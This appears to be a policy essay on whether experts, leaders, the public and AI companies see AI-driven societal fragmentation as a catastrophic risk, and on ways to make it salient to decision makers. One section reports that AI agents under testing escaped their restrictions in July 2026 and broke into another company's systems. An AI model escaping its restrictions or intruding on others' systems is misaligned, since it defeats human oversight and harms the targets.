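
Without extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining these probabilities because the categories overlap. A single disinformation campaign that ended in riots, for example, could count under three or four headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe therefore can't be calculated as if the 18 risks were independent, which would give at least 85% (1 − 0.9 to the power of 18).

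The researchers invited people they knew of, asked them to suggest colleagues and let others nominate themselves, so the panel was not a random sample of experts. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and specialists who worry about AI were probably more willing to answer. Among respondents who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. On the panel, 112 people claimed expertise in loss of consensus reality and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, which may have helped loss of consensus reality in the vote on top concerns. Only 12 respondents worked for governments and nine for companies developing the most advanced AI, so the results are weak evidence of what people in a position to act believe.

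The written comments show better than the scores why experts worry. One panellist wrote that markets, democracies and international law cannot function without a shared reality, and feared losing the coordination that prevents "species-level catastrophes". This is the strongest form of the risk-factor argument, but the panellist supported it by citing the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreement during COVID-19. People disagreed and fought long before AI, so the argument depends on how much AI adds to these harms. Another panellist, commenting on false information, thought the extra harm was limited because many people are already badly informed.

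Panellists also disagreed about who should deal with the problem, and when responsibility is unclear, everyone can easily leave it to someone else. One panellist held the companies that run AI products mainly responsible, because they choose how posts are ranked and who sees them. Another argued that developers of general-purpose AI have little technical ability to prevent the problem, and wanted users and communities to do more.

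The experts' five most severe risks included AI systems that spread false information inadvertently, such as a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice. The press release described this risk as "the creation and dissemination of sophisticated false information", which sounds like propaganda. The panel ranked neither deliberate deception nor the loss of shared facts among the top five, but a reader of the press release could easily have concluded otherwise.

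Other experts are more worried about losing control of the technology. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Specialists have detected the danger of fragmentation, and a sizeable minority consider it one of the most pressing risks from AI. They have only partly reached the second step, because they have not agreed that fragmentation could be catastrophic in the strict sense, and nobody has asked them directly whether it could.

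### Political and business leaders

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and other organisations. Of the 33 risks it covers, three are relevant here:

| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
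| Societal polarisation | 4th | 3rd | 9th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |

AI ranks eighth for 2026, 30th over two years and fifth over ten, partly because the survey used different questions. For 2026, each respondent named the single risk they considered most important, and 4% named AI. For the longer periods, respondents rated the severity of every risk. If 4% of respondents think AI is the greatest danger and the rest consider it minor, AI can rank high on the first question and low on the second.

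The World Economic Forum suggests two further reasons for the 30th place. Respondents may see harm from AI as still distant, in which case they worry about division but do not yet blame AI for it. Or they may regard AI as part of other risks, such as misinformation or war, and already have it in mind when they rate misinformation. It is impossible to tell from the rankings which explanation is right, because respondents rated the risks one at a time. They did identify a strong link between polarisation and misinformation, and the Forum writes that advances in AI help to spread falsehoods, but respondents may not share that view.

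Polarisation drops from third to ninth over the longer period as several environmental dangers move above it. This does not necessarily mean that leaders expect it to improve, because respondents expected the vast majority of risks to get worse. Attention can also shift without any change in the evidence. Respondents placed most environmental risks lower in the two-year ranking than they had a year earlier, although the scientific outlook for the climate had not improved.

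One question in the survey comes closer to measuring concern about catastrophe. Respondents most often described the outlook for societal risks over the next ten years as "turbulent", which the survey defined as upheavals and an elevated risk of global catastrophes. But the survey's societal risks also include inequality, unemployment and infectious disease, so this result is weak evidence of how respondents see polarisation and no evidence of how they see AI.

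Business executives were less worried about polarisation when a separate survey asked them about their own countries. According to the World Economic Forum, polarisation was among the top five concerns in only 16 of 116 countries, while a lack of jobs or economic opportunity was in the top five in 72. Executives may know their own countries better than the world as a whole, or people may notice division more easily abroad than at home.

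Respondents to the global survey most often chose public awareness and education (29%) as the approach with the most potential to reduce polarisation. Teaching people to recognise false content costs little and threatens no powerful company, so it is what one would expect from people who find a problem worrying but have not put it ahead of other aims. Leaders have therefore reached the third step for misinformation and polarisation, considered separately, but there is little sign that they have reached it for the claim that AI could turn division into a catastrophe.

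### The public

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 77% of Americans worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, about two-thirds of American adults were highly concerned that people would get inaccurate information from AI, and 56% were highly concerned about job losses. A smaller share of Americans, 43%, said in a June 2025 YouGov poll that they were concerned that AI might bring about the end of the human race.

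These comparisons suggest that political harm worries Americans at least as much as unemployment does, but they do not show that it matters more to them when they vote. Respondents can easily agree with every worry on a pollster's list. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds also worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. To find out which danger people would put first, a pollster would have to make them choose, as the Delphi study did with its experts.

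Concern about falsehoods extends beyond the United States. The World Economic Forum cites a survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which 58% of people across many countries were concerned about telling true from false in online news. The figure was 73% in both Africa and the United States. People also expected AI to make news less accurate and much less trustworthy. These concerns have evidently not kept people away from AI tools, since the share who used them to find information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Some of these users may distrust AI on politics but use it for other subjects, such as recipes.

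Other polls cover division without mentioning AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll in autumn 2025, 64% of American voters said their country was too politically divided to solve its problems, a much larger share than in 2020. These voters came very close to recognising fragmentation, since they thought their society was losing its ability to act together. But the pollsters did not ask what had caused the division, and respondents may have blamed the other party.

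Many Americans therefore believe that their country is dangerously divided, and many believe that AI spreads political falsehoods, but how many connect the two is unknown. A useful poll would ask whether AI is making it harder for people who disagree to trust the same sources, and how much harm this could do at worst. Without such questions, readers can easily mistake a figure like 77% for public recognition of a catastrophic danger, when it may only reflect dislike of fake videos.

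### What the official frameworks cover

Companies that develop advanced AI publish frameworks listing the dangers for which they test their models and the safeguards they promise to apply. Since the start of 2025, two of them have moved in opposite directions on persuasion:

| Document | How it treats manipulation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tracked persuasion from December 2023; removed it in April 2025 |
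| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Added harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In October 2024, called persuasion too poorly understood to include |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Since July 2025, has named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Covers influence and manipulation as a form of malicious use |

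OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, for example by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse. Under criteria introduced in the same revision, the framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model next week, since harm that builds up slowly leaves time to respond. But it admits a gradual danger only if the damage cannot be undone, and nobody can show that in advance for fragmentation. Governments neglected several of the historical dangers because the harm built up slowly, and this criterion makes slowness a formal reason to exclude a danger.

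OpenAI still has to consider manipulation in Europe. It has signed the EU code, as have Google and Anthropic. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision makers, and mentions the threat to democratic processes.

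Even so, manipulation differs from fragmentation. A chatbot can persuade people without dividing them. Agreeable assistants might also divide people when no manipulation is involved, and tests of individual models would probably miss this. If ten companies each released an assistant that made its users slightly more certain of their politics, every model could pass its test because none was especially persuasive, and the country might still become more divided.

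The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the backing of about 30 governments, has a similar gap. Its section on influence mostly concerns people who use AI to deceive others. Its chapter on broader effects on society covers jobs and human autonomy but has no separate section on the loss of shared facts. Several official documents now cover manipulation but barely treat fragmentation as a danger of its own.

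### After the intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A week after the news broke, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) cited the breach while reporting on the Delphi study, which was almost two months old by then. The experts had finished their ratings eight months before the breach, so it could not have influenced the ratings, but it gave journalists a reason to write about them.

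The response was fast compared with the historical cases. OpenAI paused some of its training and announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. In September a senator opened an inquiry into the intrusion. At the end of that month, 11 weeks after the intrusion, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. The intrusion drew the attention of people at the top of government to the danger within weeks, but by early October it had not led to a binding federal law.

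Unlike polarisation, the breach had a date, a victim and a company that could be held to account, so it could work as a focusing event. Yet European governments have legislated more on online division than the United States did on the breach. The Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms' effects on public debate and elections, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under it, partly because the company had failed to give researchers access to public data. Researchers could use such data to help establish whether feeds are dividing people, so access to it may matter more than the size of the fine. The AI Act also requires most people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Neither law limits how far a platform or an AI model may divide a society, and such a limit would be very hard to define.

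The American government has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of having helped to silence Americans. That July the administration's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation from the government's main guidance on managing AI risks. The officials behind these decisions were aware of the danger but chose not to give it priority, because they considered official action against misinformation a form of censorship, and therefore worse than the problem.

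### The present case in five steps

| Group | Misinformation or polarisation | AI-driven fragmentation as a possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in AI risk | Believed by most to be harmful | Detected; believed by some |
| Political and business leaders | Salient | Detected, but rarely separated from other risks |
| The public | Widely believed to be a problem | Unknown, because pollsters have hardly asked |
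| AI companies | Priority varies; some test for manipulation | Not tested for |
| European Union | Binding duties for platforms and AI developers | No rule aimed at it |
| United States government | Lost priority in 2025 | No sign of recognition in its AI plan |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published their warning in 2022, and the EU's duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August 2025. If those duties count as binding action, the recognition lag was about three years, shorter than for leaded petrol, ozone or the climate. But the duties cover manipulation, which is only one way AI might divide people. If the warning was sound, the lag for fragmentation itself is four years and still growing.

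## What would make the danger salient to decision makers

Many leaders worry about misinformation and polarisation, but few seem to consider the possibility that AI could fragment a society. Researchers and campaigners have tried to keep people's attention on slow or abstract dangers with methods such as clearer charts, agreed measurements, personal stories and private briefings. Most of this work was on climate change or AI in general, so the results may not carry over to fragmentation. News about political division can also make readers dislike the other party more, a drawback that news about a warming climate lacks.

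### Yes-or-no charts

People find a change more serious when they see it as an event that either happens or doesn't. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), using an invented town where people skate on the lake every winter.

In the main experiment, each of 766 Americans looked at one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Some saw a town's average winter temperature for each year, and others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. The researchers matched each temperature graph with a lake graph whose trend was equally strong. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town. Those who saw the lake graph gave an average of 7.5 and those who saw the temperatures 6.6, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen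 more than the temperature group did. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with real records from five lakes.

The researchers think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph noticed a marked break in the pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although both sets of data changed at a constant rate. A statistical model designed to find breaks made the same mistake. Ordinary variation between winters hides a slow rise in temperature, but a lake that usually froze before 1975 and seldom froze afterwards seems to have changed suddenly. The ozone hole has a similarly sharp boundary because scientists define it as the area where ozone is below a fixed level, although the layer thins gradually.

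The participants spent about two minutes on the task and saw eighty years at once, whereas people living through a change see one winter at a time. The participants also did no more than rate how serious the change was. Even a good chart may persuade only one political camp. According to PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*, a different study found that showing rising temperatures in red increased support for climate action among liberal viewers.

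A comparable chart of fragmentation would need something that people care about, that both camps can check, and that is sometimes true and sometimes false. These are some possibilities:

| Yes-or-no question | What it would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do most supporters of each main party trust at least one of the same news sources? | Shared sources | They may share only a weather channel |
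| Do most supporters of each party believe the last election count was honest? | Shared facts | The losing side usually has more doubts |
| Did the losing candidate concede once the courts had ruled? | Ability to act together | It depends on one person |
| Did the legislature pass its budget on time? | Ability to act together | Some legislatures almost never do |

The last question would be useless in the United States, where Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the mid-1970s. The question about news sources is probably the best of the four, because it comes closest to testing whether both sides of a divided society still believe any of the same people.

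The illusion that makes such charts effective is also a reason to be careful with them. In older figures from The Journalist's Resource, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said they feared the other party. A chart of whether most people in both parties were afraid would show "no" for that year, but "yes" if the Republican figure rose by two percentage points. Critics who noticed that the change depended on the choice of threshold would have good reason to distrust the chart, which would be especially damaging for a warning about lost trust. Publishing the percentages beside the chart would help, but it would also weaken the illusion.

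### Indices and thresholds

Researchers already measure political division in most countries. The best-known source is V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks academics and other experts to rate countries every year. The experts rate how far each society is split into hostile political camps, from 0 (opponents generally get along) to 4 (opponents are generally hostile). V-Dem aims for at least five experts per country on such questions. Some experts are stricter than others, so a statistical model adjusts their ratings, partly by comparing how they score the same invented countries. The model also calculates a margin of uncertainty. Another V-Dem measure, which is closer to fragmentation, covers whether the main online news outlets present major political events in a similar way.

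V-Dem publishes its ratings each spring for the previous calendar year, so a sudden change in January would take about 14 months to appear. A slow change would take much longer to stand out. If, to use invented numbers, a country's score rose by 0.05 a year and the margin of uncertainty were 0.4, it would take eight years for the total rise to reach the margin.

The experts who score polarisation also read the news, which may affect their ratings. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts' growing pessimism might explain part of the apparent worldwide decline of democracy, because more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, had changed little. V-Dem's researchers disputed this. If Little and Meng are even partly right, a campaign to publicise polarisation could raise the polarisation score without any change in how people treat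 one another.

Surveys of the public avoid that problem but have others. In the American National Election Studies, people's average rating of the opposing party fell from about 48 degrees out of 100 in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020. This is one of the longest records of affective polarisation, but it does not measure whether the two camps still believe the same sources. Questions about facts are harder to interpret, because some people knowingly give the answer that flatters their party. In a 2015 paper, John Bullock and colleagues reported that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half when participants were paid a small sum for each correct answer. Surveys for a fragmentation index could also pay for correct answers, so that the index would mostly measure real differences in belief.

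Such an index could serve as an alarm if it had a threshold. Suppose a pollster asks 600 supporters of each party every year whether they trust the national statistics office, and the alarm sounds if fewer than half of either party's respondents say yes. If the true share in the less trusting party is 51%, sampling error alone has a 31% chance of causing a false alarm each year. Requiring two low readings in a row cuts that to about 10%, but delays every real alarm by a year.

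Governments can also ignore thresholds they have agreed to. European Union rules require countries to keep budget deficits below 3% of national income, but when France and Germany exceeded the limit, EU finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure in 2003. A less demanding British rule has worked better. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining why and what the bank will do. A similar duty would suit fragmentation, since nobody knows enough to set a penalty or choose a remedy in advance. A minister who had to explain a low survey result to parliament would at least have to think about it. The governing party would also have a reason to dispute the result, so the office running the survey would need the independence that research on leaded petrol lacked.

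### Numbers and stories

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested the common assumption that politicians need experts to explain technical subjects. In late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank behind the emails. All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar. An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it.

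*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emailing legislators expert information produced 28% more engagement than a control email, and emailing them stories produced 34% more, so the two approaches did about equally well. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economic competition. This was true regardless of party, and legislators in states without any AI laws were more likely to engage.

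Clicking on a link is a very small commitment. AI policy was also new to most legislators in 2021, whereas every politician is already familiar with polarisation. Both parties can pity the victim of a wrongful arrest, but a story about a family split by a conspiracy theory will usually seem to be about one party's voters.

Statistics may be a better way to draw decision makers' attention to fragmentation. In the field experiment *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, researchers emailed election candidates about four weeks before the vote and offered them a report on climate change or schools, stressing different aspects of the problem in different emails. According to a summary by PoliSciData, 26.9% of candidates clicked when the email stressed statistics and 26.5% when it stressed public opinion. Fewer clicked when it stressed news coverage or the attention of rival parties.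 This is modest evidence in favour of an agreed index of fragmentation, and it suggests that alarm in newspapers is less effective at reaching politicians than campaigners might expect.

### Briefings and exercises

Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, started briefing British parliamentarians in person in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP's three to five staff had little time to learn more. Early advisers had told ControlAI that no politician would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but one in three of those it briefed did.

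By February 2026 ControlAI had held 140 introductory briefings and had more than 100 supporters, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She writes that growth sped up once 40 or 50 people had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues. The later totals do not show this acceleration. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it started, which is roughly eight a month. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza, counted 125 in early May 2026, or about five a month since December. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125.

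These are mainly a campaigner's own reports, and the assessment comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, as they openly declare. The politicians briefed were not a random sample, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message. There is some outside confirmation of the group's influence in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, which shows that Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with a speech on superintelligence in January 2026. That help also makes the speech weaker evidence of independent concern among peers.

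Signatures show at most that the danger is salient to those who signed. The MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Ministers have more power to set priorities, and the assessment by lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry over about 15 months, but only about one between ministers and ControlAI.

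The political scientist Adam Zelizer provides better evidence on briefings. While working for a caucus in an unnamed southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing at random who heard about which bill. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he described how information can change a legislator's position. Colleagues then take cues from the legislators who know most, which is the mechanism García Martínez describes.

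One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" That question would be harder to answer in a campaign about fragmentation. ControlAI asks for a particular law and blames neither party. But a politician told that the country is losing its shared facts will probably want to know whose fault it is. It would help to request something both parties could support, such as giving researchers access to platform data. Even so, AI policy may soon become partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how partisan triggers affect American AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan.

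Officials can also rehearse a disaster. In July 2004, American emergency managers spent a week on an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which an imaginary hurricane flooded New Orleans. The exercise was realistic and made the danger vivid to participants, but it did not make the danger a budget priority. Officials had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

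An exercise about political division can itself become a subject of partisan dispute. In June 2020 a group called the Transition Integrity Project invited former officials, campaign staff and others from both parties to act out a disputed presidential election. In their report, they warned of a contested result and possible violence, and they were largely right. Some conservative commentators presented the exercise as preparation for a coup. The organisers had included Republicans, but mostly ones who opposed Donald Trump. An exercise on AI and fragmentation would need participants whom each camp accepts as its own, and such people are harder to find in a more divided country.

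### Distant catastrophes and present harms

One objection to describing fragmentation as a possible catastrophe is that it distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none.

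Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, they lowered how serious people thought those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but a later, larger experiment found no such effect. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

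The result is reassuring about what individuals think, but it does not show that governments, which have limited attention, would consider both present and distant dangers. Fragmentation involves both, since misinformation is a present harm and the collapse of a society is a distant one. Campaigners can therefore choose which to emphasise.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend emphasising present harms. They argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that run campaigns or advise on policy, so they know the practical problem well but are not neutral observers. Their view is consistent with ControlAI's success, because spending 45 minutes with an adviser and receiving a specific request, as a lawmaker does, is different from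 scrolling past an advertisement.

Telling people what they can do about a danger may matter more than how frightening the message is. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus. Some leaflets were more frightening than others, and some came with a map of the campus clinic and a request to plan a time to go. About 28% of the students who received the map and the request got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who read a warning without them. More frightening leaflets changed attitudes but did not get more students to the clinic. Each of those two groups had only about 30 students, but a 2015 review of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages work better when they tell people that they can do something effective. The review found that frightening messages generally work, and it found no conditions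 in which they backfired, contrary to an older theory that frightened people with no remedy will deny the danger.

The film *The Day After* left viewers thinking about nuclear war more but feeling less able to prevent it. Like the tetanus leaflet without the map, the film and most warnings about AI-driven fragmentation describe a danger without showing people how to act on it. Fragmentation is also harder for an individual to act on than tetanus, because a reader can get an injection in ten minutes but can't restore a country's trust in its statistics office alone.

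### When the warning adds to the division

Publicising the danger of division can make people more divided, whereas publicising the danger of floods does not make the river rise. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, showed each of 1,587 Americans one of three newspaper articles written for the study. One described voters as deeply divided, hostile and unwilling to compromise, another described them as mostly moderate, and the third, a control, was about a television programme.

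Among people who identified with a party, readers of the article about division differed from readers of the article about moderation in several ways:

| Measure | Difference among readers of the article about division |
|---|---|
| Rating of the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100 | 3.6 degrees colder |
| Chance of giving them the lowest possible rating | 7.3 percentage points higher |
| Number of things they disliked about the other party | 0.32 more |
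| How extreme their own policy views were | 4.5% less extreme |

The article therefore increased affective polarisation while slightly reducing issue polarisation. Levendusky and Malhotra attribute both effects to the quarrelsome people journalists usually use to illustrate division. Readers do not want to resemble these people, so they moderate their own views, but they also conclude that the quarrelsome supporters of the other party are typical of it. A follow-up experiment supported both parts of this explanation.

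For comparison, people who saw more hostile posts on X for a week became about 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party, so a single article about division may do at least as much immediate damage. But the 3.6 degrees is the difference between readers of two political articles, and some of it may come from the cheerful article making its readers warmer. The researchers also questioned readers immediately and did not check how long the effect lasted. The article combined disagreement, rudeness and a refusal to compromise, so the study cannot show which of these readers reacted to.

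Douglas Ahler found in 2014 that information about a divided public made people's policy views more extreme, which conflicts with the result on moderation. Levendusky and Malhotra suggest that the results differ because his participants, who had volunteered for political surveys, were more partisan than most people, and because he gave them figures instead of a news story. If the format matters that much, a chart of fragmentation and a newspaper feature about it could have opposite effects on opinion. Writing for a general audience, Levendusky and Malhotra (2014) asked whether coverage and division could reinforce each other. Their experiment supports one half of this, the effect of coverage on dislike.

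### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

An obvious remedy is to tell people that their opponents are less extreme than they think. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans greatly overestimate how many supporters of the other party approve of political violence. Showing participants the true figures reduced their own support for violence, and the reduction was still detectable about a month later. James Druckman and colleagues found in 2023 that a similar correction reduced support for undemocratic practices among American state legislators. This second finding is some of the most relevant evidence available because legislators are decision makers.

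Other studies are less encouraging. Nicholas Dias and colleagues reported in 2024 that corrections gave people more accurate beliefs about their opponents but did little to change their own attitudes to democracy. The effect of a correction can also fade when people see another angry post that seems to contradict it.

The largest test, published in 2024 by Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues, compared 25 short treatments among 32,059 Americans. Nearly all of them reduced dislike of the other party, and stories about likeable people with different views were among the most effective. Some effects were still detectable two weeks later, though weaker. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when treatments corrected exaggerated beliefs about opponents or warned that democracy could collapse.

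So an alarming message about division does not have to make things worse. The warning of collapse described something that both parties would lose, whereas the newspaper article described unpleasant people. A warning about AI-driven fragmentation could also describe a shared loss, such as a flood that the town cannot prepare for, without quoting the angriest person from each side. But it could not honestly reassure people that they still shared most of their facts if that were no longer true.

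### Louder warnings or quieter ones

Those who want louder warnings argue that politicians will not act on a danger until everyone knows that everyone else has noticed it. García Martínez calls this building common knowledge, and complains that campaigners advertise too little. Their opponents think alarm is itself harmful. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* described narratives about existential risk from AI as fearmongering, a charge that *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer. According to CSMaP's *Scott Babwah Brennen*, researchers at New York University have argued that specialists overstated the political role of online misinformation. The experiments in which warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real videos also support the opponents' view.

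Warning decision makers directly avoids part of the dispute, because legislators can hear a briefing without the public reading about how much their neighbours despise them. This approach is limited because candidates respond to signs of public concern, and García Martínez says emails from constituents made her subject more salient to MPs.

Whether a loud campaign is worth running also depends on how long the effects last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign lowers trust in the news by one point and that a good law would raise it by five. If both effects lasted equally long, the campaign would be worth running only if it made the law at least 20 percentage points more likely. If the lost trust returned within a month and the law worked for ten years, a much smaller increase in the law's chances would justify the campaign. Most of the experiments measured suspicion or dislike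 within minutes, so neither side knows which case is more realistic. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing random groups different warnings, some with quarrelsome examples and some with a practical request. A year later, they could ask supporters of both parties which sources they still believe.
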